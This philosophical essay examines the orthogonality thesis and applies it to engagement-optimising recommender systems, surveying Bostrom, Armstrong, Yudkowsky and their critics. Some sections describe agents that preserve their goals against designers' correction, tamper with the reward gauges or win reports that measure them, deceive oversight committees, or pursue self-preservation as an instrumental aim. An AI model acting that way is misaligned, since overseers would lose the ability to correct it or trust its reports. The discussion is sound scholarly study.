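# The Orthogonality Thesis and Recommender Systems: Whether Greater Competence Brings More Humane Goals

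## What the thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that, roughly, an agent's level of intelligence does not determine its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012. It bears on whether a machine that gets better at reaching goals also gets better goals. Bostrom's answer is that nobody can count on this, even though the two can seem to go together in people, since benevolence is part of the usual picture of a wise person. The same question applies to the software that picks posts and videos for billions of people. That software has become good at predicting what each person will watch, but this does not establish that its choices have become any better for the person watching.

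### Bostrom's wording

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent pursuing almost any final goal could, in theory, have "more or less any level of intelligence". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point represents a possible agent. The highly intelligent agents on this graph include one devoted to human welfare, one that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that only makes paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has since become the stock example. Before the thesis had its name, Bostrom (2003) had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, could surpass people in moral thinking, and that its designers would still have to decide what motivated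 it.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the end. He keeps the definition narrow to avoid a debate about "rationality", which many philosophers take to include having sensible ends. He illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be highly skilled at planning around it, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone who insists that real intelligence includes good judgement about ends will reject this use of the word, but will still have to ask what a very powerful planner without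 that judgement would do.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, as earning money is for most people. The thesis concerns only final goals. Intelligence plainly does change instrumental goals, because a capable agent drops one as soon as it learns of a better means.

Bostrom admits some weak constraints, which explain the "more or less". A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is integrated with its decision-making, which also takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And an intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

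The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes further limits in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum. No agent can do well at making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Some designs are also restricted in the goals they can have. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can have only goals that are functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Such designs are consistent with the thesis, which requires only that at least one possible design exist for a given goal.

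Yudkowsky also separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that an agent could feasibly work towards, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that building its thinking involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. This addition would be false if, for instance, a paperclip maximiser had to be slightly unintelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless.

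### Possible, buildable and typical

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims. Bostrom's, the *possibility claim*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. The *buildability claim* is that people could actually make such systems, with methods they have or will have. The *no-correlation claim* is that, among the systems people actually build, knowing a system's competence doesn't help you predict how humane its goal is. The name makes these claims easy to confuse, because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal.

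A route planner shows how the possibility claim can be true while the no-correlation claim is false. The program assigns each stretch of road a travel time in minutes and searches for the route with the lowest total. If a programmer replaces the minutes with metres of road that have no billboard beside them, the same search finds the route with the least billboard-free road, just as quickly and reliably. So a highly competent planner can have a goal that is useless to the driver, and in this case such a planner is easy to build.

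Suppose that drivers abandon any planner that wastes their time, and that only firms with many customers can afford the best engineers. Nearly all the most competent planners on sale would then serve the driver. Competence and humane goals would be strongly correlated, so someone who knew only that a planner was excellent at searching could infer with some confidence that it had a decent goal. The billboard planner would still be possible. The correlation would come from the customers' choices, and it would disappear if they stopped noticing bad routes.

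In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that safety depends on the particular goals that future systems end up with, a point they credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Human intentions, technical limits and training methods will probably constrain those goals, so the thesis might be true but have little bearing on real systems. They add that anyone who expects the goals of future AI to be essentially arbitrary needs to give a clearer argument than the field has so far produced. The philosopher Leonard Dung defends the thesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, but grants that it is strictly compatible with superintelligence being very likely to have good goals. Such a result would still go against the spirit of the thesis.

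Critics sometimes argue against the wrong claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls certain disaster scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and it identifies that assumption with the orthogonality thesis. It counters that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is evidence about which minds tend to arise and how. It could count heavily against the no-correlation claim, and perhaps against the buildability claim if no other route to intelligence works, but it does not show that another kind of mind is impossible.

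Supporters make the opposite mistake when they treat the possibility claim as a reason to expect disaster. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) recalls a period when the thesis seemed to be a core motivation for many predictions of doom, and an earlier essay in which Arepo argued that it held no weight. This seems right as a point about forecasting, since we can infer almost nothing about how often something will happen from the fact that it could. Even without probabilities, the thesis has one use, which is to rule out the assumption that a clever enough machine must be good.

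The thesis supports a warning only with further premises. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis carefully, as the claim that high intelligence does not *guarantee* any particular final goal, and adds a separate premise called "alignment difficulty". This says that it is hard to give an agent the values one wants it to have, or at least hard to be confident before release that one has succeeded. Tarsney does not claim to know whether this will prove true. Bostrom likewise warns in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build, and that this applies to humane goals as much as to arbitrary ones. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, but this is a guess about engineering that the thesis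 does not support.

Bostrom pairs the thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence. He argues that certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The orthogonality thesis also does not imply that all moralities are equally good. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that these facts would move anyone who fully grasped them. The thesis could still be true if an agent can plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Yudkowsky explains the same point with the paperclip maximiser, which ranks actions by how many paperclips would result. That is a purely factual question, and the maximiser computes nothing about what is right. If it takes a person apart for the atoms, it is not disputing the value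 of human life, and its behaviour is no evidence about whether people are right to value one another.

### What recommenders measure

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) find such systems in social media, news, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising. They distinguish recommendation from search, which needs an explicit query and tends to be much less personal, and from social media as a whole, because a platform's effects depend on its display, buttons and users as well as its ranking. The legal definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, is broader and includes search results and any automated system that determines the relative order or prominence of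 what a platform displays. Under that wording, even a feed sorted purely by time would seem to count.

Engagement is measured user behaviour, such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. *Beyond Engagement*, a workshop report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recounts that early recommenders relied on ratings instead. GroupLens, built in the 1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix collected star ratings. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users were doing anyway. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history. Most recommenders today are built around a model that predicts which items will get the most engagement.

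Clicks in such a system are a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about, in this case the item's value to the reader. The proxy is reasonable because people tend to click on what interests them. It fails with clickbait, where a headline gets people to click on an article that isn't worth opening.

Economists distinguish between a revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want judging by their behaviour, and a stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. *Compass* (2026) notes that the two can differ because cognitive biases affect behaviour. They can also differ because people have wishes about their own wishes. *Recommended Selves* (2026) borrows an example from the philosophers Schuster and Lazar of someone who reliably clicks on headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now, but would much prefer not to be the sort of person who does.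 A log of that person's behaviour records the clicks but not that preference.

Stated preferences are not necessarily the true ones. Few users answer surveys, and Partnership on AI points out that those who do may differ from those who don't. People can also ask for things that hurt them. Stray and colleagues give the example of a user who has asked for dieting videos and whom the platform could infer has an eating disorder. Research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with eating disorders. What this user watches matches what the user asks for, but both may be at odds with the user's wellbeing. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, urges researchers to stop treating behaviour, preference and value as interchangeable.

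### Indifferent and hostile objectives

A recommender's objective is the quantity its builders train or configure it to maximise, which corresponds only loosely to a final goal. The thesis applies to agents with goals of some kind, and a ranking program may be an agent only in the thin sense that Dung adopts, in which attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. This thin sense is enough for asking whether greater skill brings better goals.

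Here, an objective is indifferent if it has no term for user wellbeing, so wellbeing counts only where it changes the behaviour that the system measures. A hostile objective includes wellbeing with a minus sign. If *E* is the number of minutes a feed keeps someone watching and *W* is its effect on that person's wellbeing, an indifferent recommender maximises *E*, while a hostile one would maximise −*W*.

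Suppose one feed keeps a user on the app for 40 minutes and leaves them slightly better off, while another keeps them for 41 minutes and leaves them much worse off. The indifferent recommender and the hostile one both show the harmful feed, so an observer who saw only this choice could not tell them apart. Now suppose the harmful feed makes users so miserable that they start closing the app, and it keeps them for only 30 minutes. The indifferent recommender switches to the better feed, while the hostile one keeps showing the harmful one. An indifferent recommender can therefore treat users well as long as doing so also produces the longest sessions. When a harmful feed produces longer sessions, the recommender shows that feed, however small the gain in minutes and however large the harm.

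Lerman describes the mismatch between what platforms optimise and what people value as "functional, not intended", meaning that the systems work as designed but the signals they use diverge from what users care about. Indifference in this sense is a property of the objective and implies nothing about the character of the people who chose it. Engineers may care a great deal about their users and still ship a ranking system that leaves out *W*, if only because minutes are easier to count than wellbeing.

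## Arguments that any goal can go with high intelligence

The indifferent recommender and the hostile one maximise different quantities, but they can predict and search equally well. The main arguments for the orthogonality thesis rely on this kind of separation between an agent's skill and its goals.

### One search, many goals

Bostrom observes that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. One way to write this down is to have an agent choose the policy *π* with the highest value of

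Σ *P*(*h* | *π*) × *U*(*h*)

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The sum runs over every history *h*, a complete course of events that might follow. *P* is the agent's model of the world, which assigns each history a probability under each policy. *U*, the utility function, gives each history a score, so the sum is the score the agent expects from the policy. Since *P* does not depend on *U*, a programmer can replace *U* and keep the same world model and search.

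Suppose the route planner from the earlier example can choose between two roads from a village to a station. The north road has 2 billboards and takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 40 minutes when there is a jam, an average of 24 minutes. The south road has 9 billboards and always takes 35 minutes. If *U* is minus the number of minutes, north scores −24 and south scores −35, so the planner sends the driver north. If *U* is the number of billboards passed, north scores 2 and south scores 9, so it sends the driver south. The planner uses the same information about traffic and billboards in both cases. Greater skill raises whichever score the programmer chose. For example, if the programmer adds dozens of back roads to the map, the planner may find a faster route under the first score or one with even more billboards under the second.

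Yudkowsky makes the same point with a hypothetical bribe. If rich aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They would need to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. These are factual questions, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well as someone who wanted the money. Even if it lacked curiosity, such an agent would study physics for the same reason the bribed humans would, because it helps with making paperclips.

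This is good support for the possibility claim. It also supports the buildability claim for any system whose programmers write *U* as a separate part, but it doesn't show that every capable mind has such a part. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* correctly objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation from the start, and learned systems may not separate goal from skill so neatly. But the possibility claim needs only one design that separates them.

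For some goals, no search can find actions that help. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants a hash, a scrambled numerical fingerprint, of the quantum state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work towards that, however much they were paid. Other goals have no best policy. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), an agent earns a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring *U* to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the total score only slightly.

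A more practical limit is that someone has to write *U* down. Counting billboards takes a line of code, but nobody has a formula for how pleasant a drive is. The search would use such a formula just as readily if a programmer could supply one, so the argument shows only that goals are easy to swap once they are in a form the search can use.

### The space of possible minds

Bostrom also asks readers to picture a space containing every possible mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space, however different they seem, because their brains had nearly the same architecture. All human minds form one small cluster. An intelligent alien might be far outside it, though evolution would probably have given it some concern with food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom thinks we can easily conceive of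 one that cares only about counting sand grains or making paperclips.

This argument is useful against people who cannot imagine a brilliant being with a stupid goal, because they are generalising from humans alone. It is weaker as positive evidence, because people can seem to imagine impossible things, such as a machine that prints the largest prime number.

Yudkowsky gives a numerical version of the space-of-minds argument. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, so the claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky grants that this is "exceptionally generic", since it works for any property. It would equally support the existence of a mind that plans superbly but cannot tell which of two numbers is larger. Such a mind presumably does not exist, because planning requires comparing options, and adding more candidates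 does not help when two properties exclude each other. The space-of-minds argument therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence and strange goals do not exclude each other, which the search argument provides.

Neither version shows how common any kind of mind will be. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls the conclusion of such arguments a "very weak thesis": logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. Even if 99.9% of possible minds cared nothing for people, engineers do not pick minds at random. A company that trains its systems on human writing and discards the versions that customers dislike is searching only a tiny and unusual subset of possible minds.

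### Ideal agents and a threatened society

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to extend the argument from minds that could exist to minds that could be built. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and, like Bostrom, makes exceptions for goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle. Armstrong argues for the thesis about all other goals in three steps, first for idealised agents, then for human-level systems, and then for superintelligent ones.

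The main idealised agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a starting weight, conventionally 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. Environments that predict AIXI's observations badly lose weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments by weight. No computer could carry out this calculation, but the procedure is the same whatever the reward is for. Armstrong concludes that any goal whose achievement someone can measure could be AIXI's goal.

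Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, and Hutter had claimed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it was universally optimal, which now looks too strong. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI's performance depends heavily on its prior, the weights it initially gives to possible worlds. With what they call a dogmatic prior, AIXI gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. It then follows that policy as long as the expected rewards are not too close to zero, so it never finds out that the danger is imaginary. This can happen with any policy that a computer could follow, including a foolish one. Extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis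 at random, in proportion to its credibility, and acts on it for a while.

This result weakens the premise that AIXI is supremely intelligent, but I doubt it helps opponents of orthogonality much, because the problem is the agent's beliefs. AIXI with a dogmatic prior would be just as stuck if its reward were humane.

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward signal with any continuous utility function of the agent's history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy still exists. The agent's goal still depends only on what it does and observes, so a goal about unobserved parts of the world has to be expressed indirectly.

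AIXI cannot exist in our universe, so Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's powers that is asked to design a machine that could exist here and would pursue some goal *G* as effectively as possible. If the designer would succeed, the machine is physically possible, even though the designer is not. This argument assumes that such a machine is possible, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong uses it mainly to show how much someone who denies the thesis has to accept. They must hold that, for at least one *G*, the super-designer would fail, a human society with huge resources and a million years would also fail, and no training or evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal.

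A footnote gives the society a motive. A powerful and truthful being orders it to design an algorithm with goal *G*, promising great rewards for success and destruction for failure. The being also promises that nobody will ever use the algorithm, so the designers have no moral reason to hold back.

The denier has to claim that every program the designers wrote would either lack the goal or be bad at achieving it. It isn't enough to reply that nobody would want to build a system with that goal, or that the designers would run out of time. For paperclips, the claim is hard to believe. The designers could easily write a weak program that chooses whichever of a few plans makes the most paperclips, and the denier would have to explain why no improvement to its predictions could make it highly capable without changing what it counts. A determined denier might still accept the whole list of claims.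 Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first, that no efficient algorithm with goal *G* can exist, and merely illustrate how strong that first claim is. They are not independent evidence against it.

Armstrong also argues that if the thesis is false, a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve *G* by its own efforts, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. Threatened people surely would make paperclips with great ingenuity, but their final goal would be to survive. By Armstrong's loose test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the society passes this test while the threat lasts. Someone who thinks that intelligence constrains only final goals can agree that the society would make the paperclips and still deny the thesis, so the design challenge is harder to answer.

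### What people could build

In his second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, meaning a system at least as good as an average person at any task, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. Humans already include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and a digital copy of a particular brain would presumably have that person's goals. Armstrong also suggests editing the copy, for example to replace a charity worker's devotion to saving lives with a devotion to paperclips, but admits that this is more speculative.

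A different proposal puts the threat inside the machine. One part of the program is intelligent and wants to survive. The other, which can be quite simple, measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the intelligent part if progress is too slow. The combined system then pursues the measured goal with all the intelligence of the threatened part. Armstrong compares this to employment, where people do tasks they care nothing about in order to be paid.

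This design shows that a system can serve a goal its most intelligent part does not share, but it depends on how the goal is measured. A clever prisoner may find it easier to fool the gauge than to do the work. Employees do the same when they meet a sales target by booking orders that customers will later cancel. The design would produce a high reading on the gauge, which is a proxy for the goal, and the gap between the two is likely to matter most for goals that are hard to measure, such as human welfare. The design therefore best supports the buildability claim for goals that are easy to measure, such as making paperclips.

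Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, superintelligence. People would have to build a superintelligence through some process, such as directed evolution or a system's repeated improvement of itself, and that process might be unable to produce systems with certain goals. Armstrong distinguishes two ways this could happen. *Incompleteness* means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* means that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

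Convergence would have to happen even when people tried to prevent it. Designers with an immoral goal who suspected that their AI would turn moral would do everything they could to stop it, and a system improving itself would have the same reason to protect its goal. Armstrong also suggests that if designers cannot give an AI the goal they want, accidents and bugs might produce a wider spread of goals rather than convergence. That seems right, and it means that difficulty in controlling AI is not evidence that AI will be good. Armstrong concedes that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, the claim that some goals are out of reach, because that could be true without all systems converging.

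The other main argument concerns Oracles, which are superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal *G*. The AI would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served *G*. Together they would form a superintelligence with goal *G*, so anyone who denies that such a superintelligence can exist must also deny that Oracles can. Armstrong finds it implausible that Oracles are impossible, because any superintelligence must already be able to predict the results of its own actions. This is the search argument with the world model and the goal in separate machines, and it has the same weakness. A superintelligence might predict very well and yet be impossible to turn into an honest adviser for every purpose, perhaps because it cares what people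 do with the answers.

Another suggestion is to have a large committee of human-level AIs check everything the superintelligence does. Armstrong accepts that this fails against a system clever enough to trick any such committee. Accordingly, he says that the results cannot be considered to "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, though they raise its likelihood.

Armstrong's paper gives little support to the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. It opens with a list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski, to suggest that intelligence and ethics vary independently. But a hand-picked list of famous people cannot show whether the two are correlated. Armstrong also expects the first advanced AIs to come from a specific team using specific methods and probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. On this view,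 the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning.

*Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further, claiming that superintelligences built with current methods can in practice end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. Armstrong's arguments can't establish this claim about what training produces, since they mostly concern designers who choose a goal and manage to install it.

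### Whether an agent would keep its goal

Even if designers install a strange goal, an agent that can rewrite itself might later give it up. Yudkowsky answers with a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects it to lead to murders and judges that outcome by his current values.

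The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser that considers adopting human welfare as its goal. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its present goal and 10 if it switches. It scores both futures by the number of paperclips, and the happier people in the second future add nothing to the score, so it keeps its present goal.

Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and lists exceptions. An agent might change its goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing it would take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

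Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It makes the change, since every outcome will then get full marks, and it no longer has any reason to play well.
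- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but does not foresee that a change will affect its later behaviour. It is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and does foresee the effect. It expects its altered self to lose at chess, so it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, assuming it knows what each change will do. The proof covers changes to the agent's utility function, not its inputs, so the chess player might still tamper with the program that reports its wins. Intelligence alone therefore does not keep a goal stable, because the agent also has to evaluate the future in the right way. *Preference stability*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, adds that a less advanced agent may not know which changes would preserve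 its goal.

Some philosophers reject the argument even for agents with foresight. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can abandon a goal without any failure of means-ends reasoning. For example, Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button, which she doesn't do. She does the painting her goal requires on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She therefore never neglects the means to a goal she has at the time.

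A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her choice will prevent it. The critic seems right about any agent that fits the formula for *U*, which scores the whole history, including the second day. Rhyss can still say that means-ends reasoning does not require an agent to evaluate the future this way, and the chess example supports this. Gallow concludes in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them but does not guarantee that it will.

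Goal stability supports the possibility claim by answering the objection that an agent would abandon any foolish goal on reflection. It also means we can't expect capable agents to reform themselves, which removes one way competence and humane goals might become correlated. But we can't infer from it which goals they will start with. Stability also preserves mistaken goals as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specify the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

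Computation limits this argument too. Yudkowsky reports that, as of early 2017, the most recent designs for agents that could reason about themselves and keep an arbitrary goal needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2^(2^*n*) steps for a statement of size *n*, a statement of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all real AIs to be benevolent must explain why faster versions of these designs would exist only for benevolent goals. There is no obvious reason for such an asymmetry, but the slow designs do not prove that fast ones exist for every goal.

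According to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing power. One possible reason is that when such a system retrains parts of itself, it may be able to check only goals that depend directly on its sensory data. If only certain goals can remain stable, the orthogonality thesis would be false for practical systems, and humane goals might be among those they could not keep.

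## Objections from morality and reason

The arguments for the thesis assume that a planner can take a goal as given, however clever it becomes. Many people find this hard to believe of a mind far cleverer than ours, because they would expect it to notice that paperclips don't matter. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum essay, argues that a mind 10 million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act on that conclusion if it were really rational. The essay does not present this argument as decisive, and puts the probability that the thesis is true near 50%.

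### Truth, knowledge and motive

The objection has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, meaning that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Knowing a moral truth moves an agent to act on it, strongly enough to override any conflicting goal.

A sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally if three premises are true: there are objective moral facts, the agent would discover them, and it would then act on them. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. His 2021 paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a machine whose only goal is to win games of Go, and which works out that killing everyone would help. If the first premise is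 false, there is no objective fact about whether this is wrong. If the second is false, there is such a fact but the machine may never discover it. If the third is false, the machine may know that killing is wrong and do it anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

Moral anti-realists deny the first premise. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Moral sceptics deny the second premise. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, and Dung thinks sceptics play only a minor part in current debates.

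The third premise is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In the survey, 41% of the specialists favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41), but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Even those who hold both views need not accept the third premise as stated. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), internalism requires only "at least a minimal motivation", which a stronger goal could outweigh.

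The conclusion is also less reassuring than it seems, because a moral AI might not act in people's interests. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is a decent chance that humans and AI would agree on objective values if there are any, but grants that a truly moral AI would follow those values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would kill everyone. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested leaving the Milky Way to humans.

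### Belief and desire

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of a belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which leads someone to take the pill if they have the infection and want to be cured. It contrasts this with moral judgements, which seem to motivate people by themselves. A Humean can reply that this is an illusion, because nearly everyone already has some desire to do right. The belief that killing is wrong would then have no effect on an agent that wanted only paperclips.

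The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes a conflict that Michael Smith calls "the moral problem". Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, they seem to motivate, and motivation seems to require a desire as well as a belief. The objection to orthogonality relies on the first two claims, so it has to reject or weaken the third. Some philosophers do so. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* mentions "besire" theorists, who think a moral belief can itself be a motivating state, and rationalists, who think a belief can directly produce a desire, so that believing you are obliged to give $200 to Oxfam could make you want to give it.

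Bostrom draws support from Hume's theory of motivation but does not depend on it. He gives three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs alone can motivate action.

The first reply is that an agent might have another desire strong enough to outweigh its moral motive. Suppose its belief that killing is wrong motivates it with strength 5, while its desire for paperclips has strength 100. It feels the moral motive but kills anyway. Internalists who think other motives can override moral ones should accept this possibility, but the reply does not answer someone who thinks moral knowledge always overrides other motives.

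The second is that a highly intelligent system might lack the motivating beliefs. An anthropologist can predict what a community will condemn without sharing any of its moral views, and a machine might predict all human moral opinions in the same way.

The third is that a mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, so a theory of how beliefs produce desires would not apply to it. The route planner is a simple example, since it finds the lowest total without judging what is worth doing. It is unclear whether such a system could become intelligent about the whole world. Bostrom says only that the thesis would be true if people could build one for any given goal.

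An opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to rule out all three possibilities, but Bostrom does not show that any of them actually holds for very high intelligence. They explain how the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory of motivation is false, but the positive case for the thesis has to come from elsewhere.

### What counts as moral knowledge

Dung grants internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the objection. An amoralist would be, for example, a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives sound moral advice but never feels any inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call an obligation.

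A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

The example shows that the objection may use "know" in two senses. If knowing moral truths means giving correct answers to moral questions, a superintelligence probably would know them, but the professor has this kind of knowledge and isn't moved by it. If knowing a moral truth requires being moved by it, the third premise is true by definition, or nearly so, but then we have no reason to think that skill at planning or answering questions would produce such knowledge. The objection works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "know".

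A realist might claim that nobody could fully grasp how bad agony is without wanting to prevent it. This is a claim about how minds work, so Dung's point about definitions does not refute it. The realist would still have to show that a planner without this grasp would be worse at planning. Dung similarly argues that opponents must show that some problem-solving abilities require particular final goals.

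The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations may have a common root, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, systems that become highly intelligent may usually acquire moral abilities too. Railton does not claim that they must, so his hypothesis counts more against the no-correlation claim than against the possibility claim. Dung replies that even superb moral ability does not determine a system's goals.

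People readily overlook the difference between moral competence and moral motivation. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people infer both from a machine's intelligence. This may help explain why the objection feels natural, though it doesn't show that the inference is wrong.

### Intelligence and full rationality

Bostrom can agree with the forum essay that a "really rational" mind would be moral, because his thesis is about skill at planning. He thinks even Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could have that skill. The man has no false beliefs about pain or himself, and when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

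Someone indifferent to any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays probably could not plan well. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who has this indifference and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will know every detail of that plan. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that Hortense in effect changes her final goal twice a week. By Bostrom's account, a capable agent would try to prevent such changes.

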